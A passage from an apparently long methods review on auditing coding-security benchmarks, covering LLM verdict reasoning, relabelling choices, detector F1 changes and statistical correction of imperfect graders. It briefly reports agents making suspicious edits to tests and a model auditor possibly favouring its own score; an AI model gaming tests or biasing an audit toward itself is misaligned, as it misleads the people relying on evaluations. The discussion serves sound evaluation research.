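Models that read vulnerable code have the same problem. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In the paper's example, a function removes an entry from an index, but an outdated comment beside it suggests that the function also deletes the entry. A model might trust the comment and correctly call the program vulnerable for a reason that the code contradicts.

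The 60% seems too high for most of the models tested. Two experts read four models' explanations of 64 pairs of functions, but the published table does not separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of the answers contained claims that could not be verified from the code provided. Only Claude Sonnet 5 often cited outside facts, such as CVE numbers. It did so in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. If no answer contained both an unverifiable claim and a wrong outside fact, roughly 61% of Sonnet 5's answers had one of these faults, compared with at most 28% of any other model's.

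The larger experiment is better evidence that a correct verdict is a poor indicator of sound reasoning. Hu and colleagues built VERA, a system that makes a model record each variable, memory operation and change of state in a fixed format. Ordinary software can then check much of the record against the code. Across six models, these checks found errors about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect.

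They also report that a language model judging free-form explanations missed 87% of the flawed cases that VERA caught. This comparison is less convincing because VERA checked structured records, and some errors in those records may not have appeared in the explanations.

Agreement between models is not strong evidence either. All six models wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, but all six missed only 37 real vulnerabilities. An auditor who accepted every unanimous "vulnerable" verdict would have added those 103 errors to the benchmark. (Some of the "safe" functions may contain unreported flaws, since their labels come from datasets of the kind under audit.)

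### Dividing the work

These results suggest using models to find suspicious items, execution to test claims about what code does, and people to settle questions of meaning and measure the remaining errors. A flag from a model should queue an item for checking, not change its label.

If people or programs will check every flag, it makes sense to accept a flag from any model, as in the biology audit. Requiring two models to agree is safer when the estimate will come from unchecked flags. Aggarwal and Hu required agreement when looking for tests that demand more than the task states. Their two models, from different companies, jointly flagged 89% of known faulty tasks and 4% of known good ones. One of the models alone flagged 18% of the good tasks.

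Auditors can also use the models' answers to the benchmark to choose items for review. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. Combined with a first check by a language model, the method guided experts to flawed questions with up to 84% precision.

The table applies this division of work to the labels in coding-safety benchmarks.

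| Label | A model looks for | Execution tests | People judge blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task from a fixing commit | Edits unrelated to the flaw | An exploit before and after the fix | Whether a developer could infer the security requirement |
| Static analyser's verdict | Harmless warnings and missed flaws | An attack on the suspicious code | Risky practices that no attack can demonstrate |
| Security test's verdict | Tests tied to one implementation | A different secure solution, and new attacks on code that passed | Whether a successful attack does real harm |
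| LLM judge's verdict | Claims that contradict the code | The attack that the judge describes | Whether the code meets the definition of "secure" |
| Malicious-code prompt | Dual-use requests and requests for knowledge | Nothing | Whether the request is malicious |
| Agent transcript | Suspicious edits to tests | The saved answer against the original tests | Whether the instructions or user allowed the shortcut |

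Execution may be easier here than in VulValidate because many generation benchmarks already include a working software environment. At VulValidate's price of $1.70 per item, checking 500 answers from each of four models would cost about $3,300. The auditor should still require the seven checks and an explanation based on the code before rejecting a "vulnerable" verdict, and should apply the patch check to the disputed line.

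People should review random samples of the items the models flagged, the items they did not flag and the items that execution left undecided. The reviewers should not see the models' verdicts, and at least some of them should gather their own evidence. Otherwise they may approve a well-documented search that missed a flaw.

### When the auditor is also a contestant

A company's model may audit a benchmark that also ranks that model. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in Auto Benchmark Audit, which included benchmarks from the model's own release report. This is a conflict of interest even if the model doesn't deliberately favor itself, because it may make the same mistakes when auditing a benchmark as when taking it.

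Suppose model A audits a detection benchmark with 1,000 labels and changes 100 of them. When the models were tested before the audit, A's answers matched 90 of the 100 new labels and model B's matched 60. The changes therefore raise A's score by 8 percentage points and B's by only 2. If the new labels are right, A deserves the gain. But if A misread some of the code in the same way during the test and the audit, some of its wrong answers now count as correct. The scores alone can't show which happened.

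The bias can also go the other way. Park found that GPT-5.4, when it could run the benchmark's test software, tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. A model that makes it will leave faulty tests in place, including tests that lower its own score.

Execution reduces the conflict, because a successful exploit is the same evidence whoever wrote it. But the agent still chooses what to try and when to stop. If the auditor then drops every undecided item, as VulValidate's corrected datasets do, the benchmark may lose the flaws that the auditing model finds hardest to trigger. The model could also miss those flaws when it is tested on the benchmark, in which case dropping them would inflate its score.

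The simplest precaution is to use an auditor from a company whose models the benchmark does not rank. If that is impractical, two models from different companies should audit the items separately, under rules fixed before anyone sees how the audit changes the scores. The model that repairs a test should also be different from the one that flagged it. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that they used the same model for both, so its repairs partly repeated its own earlier judgement.

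People can then test for bias by mixing 50 changed labels that raised the auditing model's score with 50 that did not, and reviewing them all blind. If they rejected 12 changes from the first group and only three from the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The auditor should then have people or another company's model review every change that raised the auditing model's score.

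## Correcting labels and scores after an audit

Once reviewers confirm that a label is false, the auditor can change it or drop the item. If the evidence doesn't show whether the label is right, the auditor can mark the item undecided. The auditor can also leave every verdict as it is and adjust only the total score, which suits graders that judge thousands of new answers.

### Relabelling, dropping and marking as undecided

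Relabelling keeps the item in the benchmark, which is useful because harmless code that a developer edited during a security fix is a realistic test of whether a detector raises false alarms. But the new label needs its own evidence, such as the failed attack and source-code explanation that *VulValidate* requires. In a generation benchmark, the equivalent is to repair the faulty test or rule and rerun it on the saved answers.

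Dropping an item takes less evidence than correcting it, and is the right choice for a damaged item that nobody can restore. But Croft and colleagues warn that removing bad items may leave too little data. Auditors are also more likely to drop difficult items than easy ones, which can make the benchmark easier.

Marking items as undecided avoids guessing but makes the score less exact. Suppose a detector flags 25 functions, and an audit finds 13 vulnerable and eight not vulnerable, and leaves four undecided. The detector's precision is then between 52% (13 of 25) and 68% (17 of 25). Dropping the four undecided functions would give 62% (13 of 21), which looks more certain than it is.

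All these choices change the mix of items. In Big-Vul, *VulValidate* confirmed 4,412 of the 10,900 "vulnerable" labels, changed 4,730 and reached no verdict on 1,758. The table shows how different ways of handling those labels would change the dataset, ignoring duplicates and conflicting copies.

| Treatment | "Vulnerable" | "Not vulnerable" | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 10,900 | 177,736 | 5.8% |
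| Relabel the false ones, leave the undecided ones as "vulnerable" | 6,170 | 182,466 | 3.3% |
| Relabel the false ones, drop the undecided ones | 4,412 | 182,466 | 2.4% |
| Drop both | 4,412 | 177,736 | 2.4% |

*VulValidate* uses the third treatment. It more than halves the share of vulnerable functions, which lowers precision even if a detector works as well as before. A detector that catches 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have a precision of 83% at the original share and about 66% at the new one.

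Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is almost useless when so few functions are vulnerable. Vulnerable functions make up 2.96% of the merged dataset that *VulValidate* releases, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right 97.04% of the time. All five detectors trained on that dataset had lower accuracy than that.

### Detector scores before and after correction

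Croft and colleagues tested LineVul, a detector based on a language model, on the labels they had checked by hand. Correcting those labels lowered its precision by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A.

These falls mostly reflect the error rates of the labels. Every function in the test sets was originally labeled "vulnerable", so every alarm counted as correct and precision was 100%. If a detector had flagged correctly and falsely labeled functions equally often, its precision would have fallen by 20%, 46% and 71%, the shares of false labels that Croft and colleagues found. The results suggest that LineVul could not tell the false labels from the true ones. They don't show how far its precision would fall on a whole dataset, where some alarms count as wrong even before the labels are corrected.

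*VulValidate* used larger test sets and the F1 score. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both precision and recall are high. In the invented audit of 100 functions, precision fell from 80% to 60% and recall stayed at 50%, so F1 would fall from 0.62 to 0.55.

The researchers first trained and tested five detectors on the original labels. They then scored the same trained detectors against corrected labels, so the fall could not come from any change in the detectors. Next they trained new copies on corrected labels and scored those on the corrected test set. Finally, they removed the relabelled functions from the test set and scored both copies again. The table gives the F1 scores on Big-Vul. (Devign is the name of a detector as well as a dataset.)

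| Detector | Old training, old test | Old training, corrected test | Corrected training, corrected test | Old training, relabelled functions removed | Corrected training, relabelled functions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.884 | 0.610 | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.782 |
| LineVul | 0.855 | 0.594 | 0.665 | 0.785 | 0.715 |
| DeepDFA | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.714 |
| ReVeal | 0.334 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
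| Devign | 0.270 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.240 |

Correcting the test set lowered F1 for all five detectors, by 0.04 to 0.27 on Big-Vul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. Retraining then raised F1 for every detector on both datasets, except ReVeal on Big-Vul and CodeT5 on DiverseVul.

The last two columns make the gains on Big-Vul less convincing. Without the relabelled functions, retraining helps only DeepDFA. After retraining, CodeT5 and LineVul also missed more of the confirmed vulnerabilities, as CodeT5's recall fell from 0.83 to 0.70 and LineVul's from 0.82 to 0.66. They seem to have learned mainly to stop flagging the kinds of function that the audit had relabelled. That is an improvement if the new labels are right, but if the audit made the same mistake many times, the detectors may have learned it. The evidence is better on DiverseVul, where four detectors still gained from retraining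 when the relabelled functions were excluded. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences as small as Devign's may be due to chance.

Scores also depend heavily on whether the auditor relabels or drops the false positives in the dataset. CodeT5, trained on the old labels, scores 0.61 after relabelling and 0.82 after dropping. Dropping hides the detector's false alarms on the functions whose labels the audit was meant to correct, so relabelling is better wherever the evidence supports it.

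DeepDFA rose from third place to first after the researchers corrected the test set. This is weak evidence that the old labels gave the wrong ranking, because the researchers also chose a new decision threshold for DeepDFA while keeping the old ones for CodeT5 and LineVul. In addition, the detectors did not all classify the same functions.

Some measures barely change when labels are corrected. LineVul's precision on Big-Vul fell from 0.91 to 0.47, while its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random vulnerable function above a random non-vulnerable one) went from 0.965 to 0.960. The relabelled functions make up less than 3% of the non-vulnerable ones, so ranking them badly has little effect on AUROC. Reporting only AUROC would therefore have hidden the effect of thousands of false labels.

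### Stricter rules and confidence tiers

Dataset builders can prevent many of these errors when they first assign labels. PrimeVul does this with two narrow rules, but it leaves out every commit in which no function qualifies, so it also loses true labels, as with the Zstandard commit.

PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, while *VulValidate* confirmed 10,561 in DiverseVul, just one of the four datasets that PrimeVul merges. Even if a tenth of those confirmations are wrong, PrimeVul's rules must have discarded more than 2,000 vulnerable functions.

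Detectors score much lower on PrimeVul. StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 0.68 when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on Big-Vul, but only 0.18 when they used PrimeVul. Better labels explain only part of the drop. PrimeVul also removes duplicates and tests models on newer commits than those used for training, and both changes make the test harder.

VulSpot, the dataset that *Beyond the Diff* introduced in November 2026, keeps more of the doubtful labels and gives each one a confidence tier.

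| Tier | Rule | Share of vulnerable C and C++ functions |
|---|---|---|
| High | The commit changes only this function, or the CVE description names it | 81% |
| Medium | The commit changes several files, and this is the only changed function in its file | 17% |
| Low | The file has several changed functions, and the commit message names this one | 3% |

VulSpot also has a "clean" flag that combines several warning signs. An item is not clean if its label is in the low tier, if identical code has the opposite label elsewhere, if the supposed fix changed only comments, or if it is a repaired function that a later CVE fix had to repair again. A researcher can train a detector on everything and test it only on clean items, or measure how much the doubtful labels matter.

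VulSpot still discards some true labels. The invented SQL injection fix changes two functions in one file, and its message mentions "user lookup" but not `find_user`, so VulSpot would not label `find_user` "vulnerable" unless the CVE description named it. If the message had named it but the CVE description had not, the label would be in the low tier and not clean. The high tier closely resembles PrimeVul's rules, so its labels may be about as accurate (86% to 92%). But nobody has audited the tiers by hand, and *Beyond the Diff* lists a manual audit as future work.

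Filtering by tier also changes the mix of projects in the benchmark. The Linux kernel supplies 75% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions. The published shares imply that it supplies about 80% of those in the high tier, probably because kernel fixes more often change a single function. A detector's score on the high tier therefore largely measures how well it does on Linux kernel code.

### Adjusting the score for an imperfect grader

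An auditor who has measured a grader's error rates on a hand-checked sample can estimate the true share of insecure programs without checking every verdict. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

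Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of secure programs that the grader passes.

In the comparison by Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL had a sensitivity of 0.34. The counts rebuilt from their results give it a specificity of 588/659, or 0.892. Suppose it flags 20% of the programs written by model A. The estimated share of insecure programs is

(0.20 + 0.892 − 1) / (0.34 + 0.892 − 1) = 0.092 / 0.232 = 40%

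The true rate is therefore about twice the flagged rate.

Suppose that CodeQL flags only 12% of the programs by a hypothetical model B. With the same error rates, the estimate is 0.012 / 0.232, or 5%. But model B may write flaws that are harder for CodeQL's rules to match. If CodeQL catches only 15% of those flaws, the estimate becomes 0.012 / 0.042, or 29%. If it catches fewer than about 14%, model B is less secure than model A, although CodeQL flags far fewer of its programs. The flagged rates alone cannot show which case is real.

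The estimate is also very sensitive to small measurement errors when the denominator is close to zero. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags secure and insecure programs equally often. With a sensitivity of 0.15, raising the specificity from 0.89 to 0.90 moves the estimate for model B from 25% to 40%.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both sampling error in the benchmark's answers and uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose CodeQL grades 1,000 answers from model A, and reviewers measure its error rates on 100 insecure and 100 secure answers. The 95% interval for the insecure share is then about 12% to 63%. If the reviewers instead checked 200 random answers from model A and ignored CodeQL, the interval would be about 33% to 47%. With a grader this weak, direct review gives a more precise estimate for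 about the same work.

A very low flagged rate is not reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor customer-service transactions, concludes that a near-zero rate from a grader with low sensitivity gives almost no information about the true rate. On SecEvalPlus, the analysers caught 4.2% of the insecure working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. If a grader with that sensitivity flagged none of 140 programs, up to about half of them could be insecure, at 95% confidence.

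### Measuring the errors for each model

Reusing one model's error rates for another saves reviewers' time, but it can fail badly. In the tests by Lunghi and colleagues, the analysers had a sensitivity of 0.938 and a specificity of only 0.139 on DeepSeek's working programs for RiskyPy. They flagged 76.8% of the working programs by Qwen2.5-72B. Putting DeepSeek's error rates into the formula gives an impossible estimate of about −120% for Qwen's share of insecure programs.

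A common remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of scientific peer review. That would count all of Qwen's programs as secure, but RiskyPy's LLM judge labeled 58% of them insecure. It is better to treat a negative estimate as a sign that the error rates don't apply.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure with LLM judges marking biology exam answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' raw marks put it 12 to 13 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen adjustment with shared error rates widened that deficit to 22 to 33 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The adjustment made the comparison worse because the judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18).

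Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence, but the intervals became too wide to be useful. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts with human verdicts on a sample of the model's own answers and uses the grader only to refine them:

estimate = reviewers' rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all answers − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the grader becomes less informative. Suppose reviewers find that 28% of a sample of model B's answers are insecure, and CodeQL flags 10% of the sample and 12% of all the answers. With a J of 0.042, λ is about 0.08 and the estimate is 28.2%, so CodeQL has almost no influence. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, giving 13 to 15 points.

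An auditor should therefore measure a grader's errors on each model's code before trusting a ranking. A nonsignificant difference in J between two models is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both, because a small sample can miss a difference that matters. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the difference in J was not significant, yet adjusting the scores with shared error rates put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, although the two models were practically tied.

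### What an audit report should publish

Other researchers need enough material to check the verdicts and to recalculate the scores under a different definition. An audit report should include:

- **The sample.** List the items and the benchmark version, and explain how the auditor drew them. For a generation benchmark, include the models' saved answers and the grader's output.
- **The definition.** State what makes a label true, with the rules for borderline cases such as callers of vulnerable code.
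- **The reason notes.** Publish each reviewer's original verdict and note as well as the verdict after discussion. *VulValidate* also releases the evidence behind its decisions, with software environments for rerunning many of the attacks.
- **The codebook.** Give the definition, an example and the count for each kind of error.
- **The undecided items.** Say what the reviewers tried and what evidence was missing, so that someone else can continue.
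- **The scores.** Give the original and corrected scores with confidence intervals, and show how far the undecided items could move them. For an adjusted score, add the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model. Fiedler also recommends reporting J, and the difference in J for any comparison between models.

The intervals should account for answers that share a task. One way is to draw a random sample of whole tasks, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculate the score each time. For a comparison between two models, each sample should include both models' answers to every task drawn.

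The corrected benchmark needs a new version number, and the old labels should remain available. Researchers can then rescore saved answers from older models with the corrected labels instead of comparing scores from different versions of the benchmark.
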